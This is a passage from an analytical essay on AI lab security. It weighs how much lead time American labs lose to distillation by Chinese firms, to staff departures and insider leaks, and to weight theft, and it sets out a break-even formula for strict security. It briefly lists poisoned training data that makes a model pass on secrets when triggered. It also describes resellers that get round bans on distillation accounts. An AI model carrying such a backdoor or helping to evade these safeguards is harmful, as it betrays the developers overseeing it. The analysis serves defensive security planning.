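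Nobody has measured the gain, according to the June CNAS report, because researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and they have neither the data nor the base model. CNAS relies on indirect evidence instead. A Fudan University researcher has said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and China's industry for producing expert training data is much smaller than that of the United States. CNAS also argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to such trouble unless distillation helped them. That is convincing, but the time saved could still be small, because a company short of chips might buy answers to save computing power even if it finished only a few weeks earlier.

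In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies conclude that it makes timelines "significantly shorter", but don't estimate by how many months. They also dispute DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

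The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after R1 and the original V3. Perhaps the data went into later versions. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, so an entry on a list doesn't always mean that a company extracted something secret.

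The agencies and Lambert also disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher because it came out too late. Moonshot announced K3 four to six weeks after Fable 5's release, which left too little time for a new main training run but enough to add data to the final tuning. The agencies may know of access that the public doesn't, but data that arrived so late can't explain much of K3's strength, especially since thezvi attributes many of its gains to its size.

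Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to the Hindustan Times. That is about eleven times the February total, although a message may not be the same unit as an exchange and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the accounts. Distillation was clearly common by then, but the figures measure how much the firms collected, and how many months they gained remains a matter of judgement.

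### What distillation is worth in months

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap between Chinese and American AI could almost double without distillation. The Hindustan Times puts the present gap at three to six months, so losing distillation would add nearly another three to six. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference between 13 months and six and a half mainly to distillation, which gives a similar ratio. Neither figure comes from an experiment, and the second may include the effects of other factors.

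Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have consistently trailed the best American ones by a few months. Mahmood thinks a regular cycle of copying followed by release explains this steady gap better than independent innovation does. He says the American lead might be far larger than seven months without distillation.

A lag can stay constant without any distillation. Suppose both countries' effective computing power, meaning chips multiplied by the efficiency of their methods, doubles every D months. If the leader has k times as much as the follower, the follower reaches any given level log₂(k) × D months later. With k = 16 and D = 3.25, the figures behind the 13-month estimate, the lag is 13 months both this year and next. A steady lag shows only that the two are growing at similar rates. Evidence for distillation would have to be a lag shorter than we would expect from the difference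 in chips.

Several other things could shorten the lag. American labs serve far more customers, so Chinese firms may put a larger share of their chips into research. If their share were twice that of American labs, the effective ratio would fall from 16 to 8 and the lag from 13 months to under ten. Rented and smuggled chips would shorten the lag further, and followers who tune their models to public benchmarks look closer than they are. Mahmood also compares distillation only with independent innovation, but a rival that learns from a release which method works and then builds its own version would also follow the leader at a regular distance. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI treats copying rivals' methods as a separate way for labs with little computing power to keep up, and doubts that such labs find new methods faster than richer ones.

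The history is also short. Epoch AI's measurements of the Chinese lag have varied widely since 2023, and the steady stretch Mahmood describes covers little more than a year and only a few generations of models. Distillation could explain that steadiness, but other causes could have produced much the same pattern.

Comparing individual skills is no more conclusive. CNAS points out that distillation would explain why Chinese models do better on mathematics and science than on abstract puzzles, because mathematical and scientific skills may be easier to extract. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers spent their limited resources on commercially useful abilities.

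Sceptics accept that Chinese developers use American outputs but think the effect is small. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) grants that frontier outputs give a model an excellent start in reasoning, but argues that they are not the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would not do much damage. Lambert does not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese labs' later training, and doubts that its effect is easy to express as a time gap. Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions against the companies involved, but even they concede in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that the size of the transfer is unclear and disputed. Brundage points out that models built with distillation have still trailed the ones they learned from.

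Others defend distillation. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter opposing a ban on open weights, and OpenAI added its name days later, the think tank CEPA reported. They rejected the charge that Moonshot had built Kimi on stolen material, and argued that policymakers should not confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation. Chinese officials told American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique, according to Reuters. Fudan University's centre for AI governance regards American talk of theft as politicised. This dispute is mostly about what the law should allow, but a legal technique can shorten the leader's lead by just as many months as an illegal one. The signatories have a commercial interest in their position, as does Anthropic, which cites distillation in support of export controls.

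Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test. The company says they have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it doubts that this will last. If distillation is worth three to six months, the Chinese labs that relied on it most should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a cut-off would be a temporary setback for some companies, mainly the independent ones, because large firms such as ByteDance have plenty of data of their own. Comparing the independent labs with the large firms would tell us more than another year of a steady average gap. It would still be an imperfect comparison, since a lab that loses access to Claude can turn to another American model or to an open Chinese model that has already learned from one.

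Until then, a reasonable guess is that distillation brings Chinese developers one to six months closer to the frontier. The upper end follows Khan's estimate, and the lower end allows for the sceptics being right. There is no comparable evidence for American competitors, because the disclosures concern Chinese firms.

### Released models and withheld ones

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so an outsider can distil a model directly only if it can query that model. Before release, theft is the main way for a rival to get access to the model itself. After release, the rival can learn from the outputs while it waits, so the weights become less valuable to it.

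In the earlier example, a rival nine months behind gained about six months by stealing a model one month after the leader finished it. That nine-month lag already includes any help the rival gets from distillation. If the leader releases the model three months after finishing it, the rival gains about four months by stealing the weights on release day, or about one month by stealing them three months later. Weight security therefore mainly protects unreleased and very recent models, along with abilities that distillation transfers poorly.

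Hacking is probably one of those abilities, because the public versions refuse many hacking requests, so a distiller gets few good examples to learn from. Kimi K3's poor results in turning browser flaws into working attacks fit this explanation, although a shortage of chips would also produce them. For a lab worried mainly about dangerous skills, weight security may stay worthwhile long after release.

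The caps on outgoing data that protect unreleased weights do nothing against distillation. At four bytes a token, the 150 to 400 billion tokens Lambert estimated come to 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, a sizeable fraction of the size of a frontier model's weights. Spread over 24,000 accounts, that is 25 to 67 megabytes each, which looks like ordinary use. Labs have to look for other signs, such as accounts that run around the clock or reach their limits as soon as they open. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists these among the agencies' indicators and adds that providers can quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model.

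Such defences drive away customers more than they slow research. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5 to 7% of its revenue, partly because it now charges for requests that Claude refuses. The defences also have gaps. A developer may see little of the traffic when customers reach its model through a cloud company that promises privacy. Resellers, which Chinese users call transfer stations, replace banned accounts faster than providers can close them. CNAS found one that lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses.

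A lab could stop rivals from distilling its best model directly by keeping it internal, but it would lose the income from selling it. Some of the model's ability would probably still reach rivals. Labs use internal models to write training data for the ones they release, as Lambert notes, so a rival that distils the released model learns indirectly from the internal one.

Withholding its best model to prevent distillation also gives a lab more reason to guard the weights, because stealing them would gain a rival more time. If withholding the model lengthened the rival's lag from 9 months to 13, a theft that let the rival use the weights three months after the model was finished would gain it 10 months instead of 6.

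## Allowing for ideas that leave with staff

A lab that keeps its best model off the market denies rivals the model's outputs, but the people who built the model still know how to build it. They speak at conferences, have friends at other labs and change employers. Weight security does not protect the part of the lead that is lost this way.

### Why ideas are hard to contain

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that an idea's exposure depends on how complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A thief could get a training recipe, for example, by stealing the code, copying an internal document or getting one of its developers to talk.

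Large systems are less likely to leave with staff, because nobody can memorise a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. But the most valuable ideas aren't necessarily the largest. Participants in RAND's workshop said the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

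Data caps therefore do almost nothing to protect ideas. At 1.3 megabytes a second, the 2 terabytes of weights in Dean's forecast would take about 18 days to copy out, while his kilobyte of key ideas would take less than a thousandth of a second. Dean also assumes employees can probably reproduce the secrets from memory, so a thief may not need the network.

### RAND's 44 routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which an attacker could obtain a lab's ideas. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six:

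- former employees who pass on what they know
- elicitation, in which someone steers an innocent-seeming conversation towards secrets
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model pass on secrets when triggered

Most of the new routes carry too little information to steal a model. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which American intelligence didn't find until 1952. A device like that could transmit the conversation in a research meeting, but not a file of several terabytes.

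RAND's expert panel rated routes through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Even an amateur with $1,000 has a realistic chance with some methods, such as finding exposed passwords, tricking an employee or approaching a former one. These methods exploit the lab's own mistakes, so they take little skill. Researchers who are used to open discussion may give information away without noticing, and some former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary.

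These ratings show that the attack routes are feasible, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone uses them. Each expert judged whether an attack was feasible, and RAND combined the answers into a five-point score. A high score means most of the panel thought the attack could work, so it can't be turned into a yearly probability.

A lab's AI tools can also leak ideas between teams. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may suggest a secret method to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it. The agents that are supposed to make strict security less burdensome would therefore need the same restrictions as people.

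### How many insiders might be leaking

Dean quantified the insider threat for the AI 2027 scenario. He counts employees as having privileged access if they may see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of the past month's secrets, and as compromised if they are passing such material to the other side, as spies or under pressure.

Dean's figures are all assumptions. He gives the leading American lab about 1,000 employees with this access in 2024 and about 2,000 in 2026. He assumes that 0.5% are compromised at first and that the share peaks at 1% in 2026, which would be five people in 2024 and 20 in 2026. He considers the 0.5% roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the most important employees of the Manhattan Project. He also thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal something important without a researcher's help.

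In the scenario, the lab cuts the number of people with access to 200 during 2027 and to about 100 by the end of the year. If each person is compromised with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leaker at 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
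| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% |

The even odds that security specialists gave for a project with 200 carefully selected researchers imply a rate of about 0.35%, slightly below Dean's starting figure. Careful selection could lower it further, but the table shows that a lab would have to restrict its main secrets to a few dozen people to expect no leaker among them. Dean's lab can make its cuts because AI does most of the research by then. A lab that still depends on hundreds of researchers has to rely on compartments, which limit what each spy can reach but don't keep spies out.

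### Changing employers

A researcher who joins a competitor and takes only what she remembers usually breaks no law. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce non-compete agreements in ordinary employment contracts, so a lab there can't stop her from starting at a rival the following week. It can hold her to a confidentiality agreement and sue if she takes files. But she is free to use her general skill and experience, which are hard to separate from a secret that can be stated in one sentence.

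Two lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI show how little the courts can do to stop ideas from leaving with staff. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, and a month later it sued OpenAI, accusing it of luring employees away and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the second case because xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had instead pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

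xAI amended its complaint, and in June she dismissed it for good, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. She found that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. The litigator Sarah Tishler explained the legal test in a comment reproduced in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*. A company has to show that its competitor actually received and used the secrets, and downloaded files are not enough on their own. The rulings did not decide whether any of the eight had taken anything, only that xAI had failed to connect OpenAI to it.

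Staff who leave lawfully for competitors probably outnumber spies. If 5% of Dean's 2,000 insiders moved to a competitor each year (an invented rate), 100 people would leave, compared with the 20 he assumes are compromised at the peak. But what a former employee knows about the lab's secrets goes out of date after she leaves, much as stolen weights do, while a spy who stays can report new results every month. Former employees and spies also help different rivals, since most people who leave a San Francisco lab for a competitor presumably stay in the United States.

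Some researchers return to China. Trade-secret law also applies to them, but an American lab would find it much harder to prove what a Chinese company had received and used. Even an exact count of returning researchers would be a poor measure of the loss. One member of the team that trained the newest model may bring back more useful knowledge than fifty people who left the field's leading labs two years ago, because competitors have since rediscovered or published much of what those fifty knew.

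### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an insider involved technical documents about the machines on which Google trains its models, not weights or a clever idea. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a network card. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

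While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if Ding was in the office while he was in China.

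In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence was insufficient to show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The usual range for the sentence was zero to six months. The State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, and he is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

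The case is weak evidence about lead time, because the court had to decide what Ding took and what he meant to do with it, not whether any Chinese company built a better system as a result. It is better evidence about detection. Ding moved thousands of pages over roughly a year, which software that monitors outgoing files is designed to catch. If he had memorised one good training method and described it in conversation, that software could not have detected it. Prison sentences of this length are also unlikely to deter someone who expects to become rich in another country.

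### What an idea is worth in months

RAND estimates that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, an idea that makes training g times as efficient is worth 12 × ln(g) / ln(3) months of algorithmic progress, so one that doubles efficiency is worth about 7.6 months.

A lead measured in months of capability shrinks by less than that, because larger training runs also advance the frontier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that training compute grows roughly fivefold a year. Combined with better algorithms, this increases effective computing power fifteenfold a year. The same idea then equals 12 × ln(2) / ln(15), or about 3.1 months of overall progress.

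| Efficiency gain from the idea | Months of algorithmic progress | Months of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 times | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 times | 25 | 10 |

The last row corresponds to Aschenbrenner's estimate that the labs' secrets together give at least a tenfold gain. If he is right, a rival that obtained all of them and could use them would make up more than the measured lead over China. The table's months are based on rates from past years, so they could be somewhat off today.

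The rival would usually gain less than the table shows. It needs the chips, data and engineers to use the idea, and if the idea applies to the main training run, the rival has to wait for its next run. The idea may also suit the leader's hardware or architecture better than the rival's, or overlap with methods the rival already uses. If the rival has a method that gives 1.5 times the efficiency and replaces it with a new one that gives 2 times, the improvement is only 1.33 times, worth about 1.3 months.

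The advantage also ends once the rival would have found or read about the idea anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this period the idea's shelf life and say it can range from weeks to years. But a person who leaves knows which experiments failed as well as which succeeded, and that can save a follower with few chips a lot of computing power, a saving that isn't counted in efficiency figures.

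A continuing leak brings the leader's ideas to the rival sooner. As an example with invented delays, suppose a Chinese developer would pick up the leader's methods nine months late without leaks, through publications and its own experiments, and three months late with them. Leaks would then put it six months further along in algorithms, which multiplies its effective computing power by 3^(6/12), or about 1.7, and brings it 2.4 months closer to the frontier. If the leaks carried only half of that value, it would gain 1.2 months. Since a rival can't use everything it hears, I would guess that leaks through people are worth half a month to two months to Chinese developers. The figure is probably higher for American competitors, who have the chips to use what they learn and can hire the people who know it.

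These months are already part of the measured lag, because Chinese models trail by six to eight months with today's leaks in place. Subtracting them would count the leaks twice. The leak estimate shows roughly how much the lead might grow if a lab could stop the leaks, which no lab is likely to do completely.

Leaks also make stolen weights more valuable, because a thief that keeps hearing about the leader's new methods can improve its copy faster. In the earlier example, a thief that advanced at 75% of the leader's pace still had half of its gain after a year, while one that advanced at 50% had none left. A lab that protects its ideas reasonably well would therefore lose less of its lead if its weights were stolen.

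### What it would take to stop the leaks

A lab can reduce some of these leaks without much disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend training staff to recognise attempts to elicit information and reminding departing employees what they may not pass on. Because many ideas lose their value within months, even delaying a leak is useful. A lab that keeps a new method secret until its next model is out has already had much of the benefit.

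These steps won't stop a determined state. RAND's higher levels for protecting ideas intrude on employees' private lives. At the fourth level, staff would have to report certain relationships and be checked when they leave secure rooms. The lab would also review their social media posts and make them take holidays, so that their stand-ins might notice anything odd. Even with rules like these, Dean expects the American project to protect its weights at the top level by the end of 2027 but its secrets only in 2028, with the help of superhuman AI surveillance.

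Such rules could make the leak worse if one lab introduced them alone, because California law lets employees who dislike them move to a competitor with looser rules. If the rules drove out an extra 5% of 2,000 insiders, 100 people would take what they know to other labs, while the rules would remove at most 20 spies, on Dean's assumption. This might still be worthwhile if the concern is China, since most of the 100 would stay in the country. But it would probably hurt the lab overall, by slowing its research and sending staff to its closest competitors.

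## Working out which loss is larger

Strict security and theft both take months off a leading lab's lead, so one formula can compare them. No author cited so far has published such a formula. The formula below and its results are original. Most of the formula's inputs are illustrative numbers, chosen to fit the evidence on the lead, the slowdown from security and the value of stolen weights.

### The formula

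A lab that works under strict security for T months and loses a share s of its progress in each of them ends up s × T months behind where it would have been. With the one-off switching cost C, the loss is

cost = s × T + C

A theft moves the rival forward by L − d months, where L is the leader's lead, counting unreleased models, and d is the delay before the rival puts the copy to work. At the end of the period the rival still has a share r of that jump. Security only helps if it prevents a theft that would otherwise have happened, so the expected saving is

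saving = Δp × r × (L − d)

where Δp is the fall in the chance of a theft during the period. If security lowers the chance from 80% to 30%, Δp is 0.5.

The break-even slowdown, s*, makes the two sides equal:

s* = (Δp × r × (L − d) − C) / T

A lab keeps more of its lead with strict security if and only if it slows by less than s*. If strict security saves less lead time than the lab loses in switching to it, s* is negative, and the lab loses lead time overall even if research runs at full speed after the switch.

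The saving is an average over very different outcomes. With Δp at 0.5 and 3.5 months at stake, security saves 3.5 months half the time and nothing the other half, but it slows the lab by the same amount either way. A lab that could not recover from losing 3.5 months might reasonably accept a slowdown longer than the average saving to avoid that loss.

### A worked case

| Input | Value | Kind of number |
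|---|---|---|
| Public lead over China | 6.5 months | Measured on released models |
| Extra internal lead | 2 months | Illustrative, guided by a few known release dates |
| Rival's delay, d | 1.5 months | Illustrative |
| Retained gain, r | 0.5 | Judgement |
| Fall in the chance of theft, Δp | 0.5 | Illustrative |
| Period, T | 12 months | Chosen for convenience |
| Switching cost, C | 0.5 months | Illustrative |

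The lead is 8.5 months, so a theft moves the rival forward by seven months, of which 3.5 remain after a year. Strict security lowers the chance of theft by 50 percentage points, which gives an expected saving of 1.75 months. Subtracting the half month lost in switching leaves 1.25 months, so strict security breaks even if it slows the lab by about 10% over the year.

Two months of extra internal lead is plausible. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave its employees access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and gave a small group of partners access on 7 April, six weeks later. It released Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, to the public in June, three and a half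 months after employees first had access to Mythos Preview. The rival's own release delay reduces the figure.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck argues that competition now pushes labs to release models soon after training and evaluating them, which would make two months too high an estimate of the internal lead. But he expects longer delays if one company pulls ahead because its AI speeds up its research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep research-capable models internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but their answers suggest that the internal lead is more likely to grow than to shrink.

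Three of the other inputs favour security. The retained gain of 0.5 is the upper end of the earlier guess for a Chinese developer, and it means the rival improves the copy at about 71% of the leader's pace. The delay of 1.5 months is half as long as in the earlier example. Only a lab that has already prepared its facilities and tools would lose just half a month to switching, and an unprepared one might lose one to three months. Even so, the break-even slowdown only just reaches the bottom of the 10 to 20% range guessed for an air-gapped network. At a 15% slowdown, the lab would lose 2.3 months to security and save 1.75.

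The input that most favors strict security is the 0.5 fall in the chance of theft, because it assumes a year in which a state makes a top-priority attempt. It lies between the earlier guesses that security would lower the chance of such an attempt succeeding by 0.3 at SL4 and by 0.75 at SL5. If the chance that a state tries at all is 20%, SL5 lowers the chance of theft by 0.15. The saving is then 0.53 months, barely more than the time lost in switching, and the break-even slowdown is 0.2%. At that chance of an attempt, strict security would lose more lead time than it saves at any realistic slowdown.

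The formula also gives the fall in the chance of theft that a lab would need to justify a given slowdown. With the other inputs unchanged, it is:

| Slowdown | Cost over a year | Fall in the chance of theft needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 months | 31 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.7 months | 49 points |
| 15% | 2.3 months | 66 points |
| 20% | 2.9 months | 83 points |
| 30% | 4.1 months | Impossible (over 100 points) |

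The estimate of lead lost to security assumes the rival keeps its own pace, so it is too high for a follower that depends on the leader's results and slows down with it. If half of Chinese developers' speed comes from the leader, as the gap between 13 months and six and a half suggests, a month lost to security shortens the lead over them by only half a month. The break-even slowdown in the worked case then rises from 10% to 25%. This correction would be much smaller for American competitors.

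### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time. The low value for the lead is the smallest gap Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models since 2023, plus two months. The high value is scaling01's projection that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch.

| Input (value in the worked case) | Worse for security | Break-even slowdown | Better for security | Break-even slowdown |
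|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of theft (0.5) | 0.15 | 0.2% | 0.75 | 18% |
| Retained gain (0.5) | 0.25 | 3% | 0.75 | 18% |
| Lead (8.5 months) | 6 months | 5% | 11 months | 16% |
| Rival's delay (1.5 months) | 3 months | 7% | 0.5 months | 13% |
| Switching cost (0.5 months) | 1 month | 6% | 0.2 months | 13% |

The break-even slowdown is 48% with every input at its better value, but with every input at its worse value, security never saves more lead time than it loses. The fall in the chance of theft, the retained gain and the jump are multiplied together, so halving any of them has the same effect, but some are much less certain than others. Plausible values for the jump differ by a factor of about two, while those for the fall in the chance of theft run from 0.06 (SL4 in a year when a state has a 20% chance of trying) to 0.75. Better measurements of the lead would therefore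 help less than better evidence on whether a state is trying to steal the weights and whether the defences would stop it. Evidence on the retained gain would be the next most useful, because that gain could be close to zero for a rival with few chips.

The worked case treats the stolen model only as a head start. If the copy also speeds up the rival's overall progress by 25% for the whole year, the rival gains three more months. Half of that, 1.5 months, counts towards the saving, which rises to 3.25 months, and the break-even slowdown rises to about 23%. The 25% is an assumption taken from the AI 2027 scenario, where it is the largest speedup a rival could get from the stolen Agent-1. A rival with its own research models would gain about two months instead of three, which lowers the break-even slowdown to 19%. That is still slightly higher than any single change in the table gives.

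A shorter lead weakens the case for strict security. Suppose distillation and replication improve until the lead, including unreleased models, is only three months. The jump is then 1.5 months and the expected saving just under 0.4 months, which is less than the switching cost. Strict security would then lose the lab more lead time than it saves, however little it slows research. With the other inputs unchanged, the same holds for any lead under three and a half months.

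The length of the period also matters, because the rival's gain from a theft fades while the slowdown keeps adding up. If the lab keeps strict security for two years and faces the same risk of theft in each, only a recent theft affects its lead at the end. Strict security still saves 1.75 months, but the slowdown lasts twice as long, so the break-even slowdown halves to 5%. If the lab needs its lead at a particular moment six months away, the rival would by then keep three quarters of its gain from a theft today, and the break-even slowdown is 35%.

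The formula compares the two losses at the end of the period, which suits a lab that cares about its position on a certain date. A lab that profits from its lead all year should compare average losses instead. Over the year, the loss from a theft falls from 7 months to 3.5, averaging 5.25 months, while the loss from the slowdown grows from zero. On this measure, the break-even slowdown is also about 35%.

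### Weight security on its own

A lab can tighten security without a complete lockdown. Suppose it caps outgoing data and restricts access to the weights, which slows research by 3% and loses 0.2 months in the switch. Over a year, the lab would lose 0.56 months of lead. If these measures cut the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, they would save an expected 1.05 months, nearly twice the loss. The 3% slowdown is within the 1 to 5% guessed for these measures. The 30-point cut is what SL4 would achieve in a year when a state attacks, but nobody has shown that these two measures alone would get a lab to SL4.

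Security measures beyond protecting the weights may add little, which is hard to see when security is treated as one package. In the worked case, the air-gapped regime loses 1.7 months of lead time at a 10% slowdown and saves 1.75, so it seems just worthwhile. But a lab that already protects its weights would save only another 0.7 months by moving to the air-gapped regime and would lose another 1.14. The air-gapped regime is better than protecting the weights alone only if its total slowdown stays below about 6%.

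The cap on outgoing data may save more lead than this, because it also delays a theft that succeeds. If copying takes three months longer, the rival's delay rises from 1.5 months to 4.5 and its jump shrinks from seven months to four. If the cap also lowers the success rate from 80% to 50%, it saves an average of 1.8 months of lead per attempted theft, compared with 1.05 without the added delay. The lab then saves more lead than it loses if the chance of an attempt during the year is above about 31%, compared with 53% without the delay. At the 20% chance used earlier, it still loses slightly more lead than it saves.

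A state that can't get the weights may try for something else, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that less ambitious operations can also erase a substantial part of a developer's lead. If a blocked thief instead steals ideas worth one month of lead, the security step that delays the lab only slightly saves 0.75 months rather than 1.05. In a year with an attempt, that is still more than the delay it causes.

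Aschenbrenner would protect the ideas first, arguing in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, that the coming breakthroughs will matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. Whether he is right depends on how much lead time the secrets are worth, which the formula can't settle. If leaks through people are worth half a month to two months to Chinese developers, as guessed earlier, stopping every one of them would save at most two months, while the slowdown from the strictest regime would alone lose the lab 2.4 to 4.8 months a year. If the secrets are worth a tenfold gain in computing power, or about ten months of progress, stopping half of the leak would save five months, and a 30% slowdown would be worth accepting.

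He also predicted in 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That time has passed, and in mid-2026 the best Chinese models were still six to eight months behind on most measures. Perhaps the breakthroughs did leak but Chinese labs lack the chips to use them. Even then, the secrets would be worth less, for now, than his estimate implies.

### Counting leaks only once

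The measured gap of six to eight months already includes whatever Chinese developers had gained from distillation, departing staff and fast followers. Subtracting something for each of these from the measured lead would count them twice.

A lab should subtract from its lead only the growth it expects in these leaks, and add any reduction. In the worked case, deducting three months for distillation and one for departing staff would wrongly cut the lead from 8.5 months to 4.5 and the break-even slowdown from 10% to 2%. Someone who expects the leaks to grow by one month should use a lead of 7.5 months, which gives a break-even slowdown of 8%. If the labs' new defences put the rival three months further behind, the lead would be 11.5 months and the break-even slowdown 17%. The three-month lead in the earlier variation therefore assumes that leaks will grow by 5.5 months, and today's leaks alone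 don't justify it.

Estimating the retained gain can introduce a second kind of double counting. A rival can distil the leader's next public model whether or not it stole the last one, and the 8.5 months already includes that help. A lab should therefore lower the retained gain for things that slow the rival's work on the copy, such as a shortage of chips, but not for distillation.

Buck notes in a footnote that developers of open-weight models probably distilled a good deal, so the gap in capability understates how far behind their algorithms are. A rival whose algorithms are a year old would have trouble improving a stolen model, even if its own best model trails by only six months. The capability gap is still the right starting point for the jump, but this suggests a retained gain below 0.5.

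### How the estimate goes wrong

Double counting and treating security as one package are not the only mistakes that make the answer misleading.

Using the public lead for an unreleased model is the easiest mistake to fix. CAISI's eight-month figure, like the other measured figures, compares only released models. Using the public lead of 6.5 months in the worked case lowers the break-even slowdown from 10% to 6%. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of unreleased models is the real danger to the United States, and the arithmetic supports this as far as lead time is concerned.

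Whether the lead is measured from past releases or forecast can matter even more. scaling01 found Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by release dates. But if their trends continued, Moonshot and Z.ai would need about 8.6 and 8.8 months after the launch of Mythos Preview to match it, and the trend for all leading Chinese models gave the 11 months used in the table. With no internal lead, the break-even slowdown is 2% for a lead of 4.4 months and 16% for a lead of 11. The forward-looking figure is better for assessing a theft, though it depends on a forecast. The choice of benchmark adds uncertainty, as *How far behind are open models* puts open models 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. In the worked case, each additional month of lead raises the break-even slowdown by about two percentage points.

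A lab can also make the opposite mistake by ignoring the time before the theft. If a model has been finished for three months when the theft begins, the rival's delay should include those months, which lowers the break-even slowdown to about 4%.

A successful rival gains more if it can steal repeatedly. If it steals a new model every six months, its lag ranges from 1.5 to about 3.3 months, and the leader loses about six months of lead on average, instead of 3.5 with a single theft. The break-even slowdown rises to 21% if security halves the chance of the whole series of thefts. But repeated attempts also make it harder for security to work. With two independent attempts, the thief succeeds at least once in 75% of cases at SL4, compared with 96% at today's level. SL4 therefore lowers the chance of theft by 21 points, instead of 30 with a single attempt, while SL5 lowers it by 86 points. Against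 a persistent state, partial security therefore loses much of its value, while very strong security becomes more valuable.

Assuming that security works from the first day is the error most likely to make a lockdown look better than it is. Dean expects even a top-priority, government-backed effort to take about 12 months to raise weight protection from SL3 to SL5, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers could make some improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated. If protection rises evenly over 12 months and an attempt is equally likely at any time, the lab gets half of the expected saving in the first year. If the full slowdown also applies all year, the break-even slowdown is 3%.

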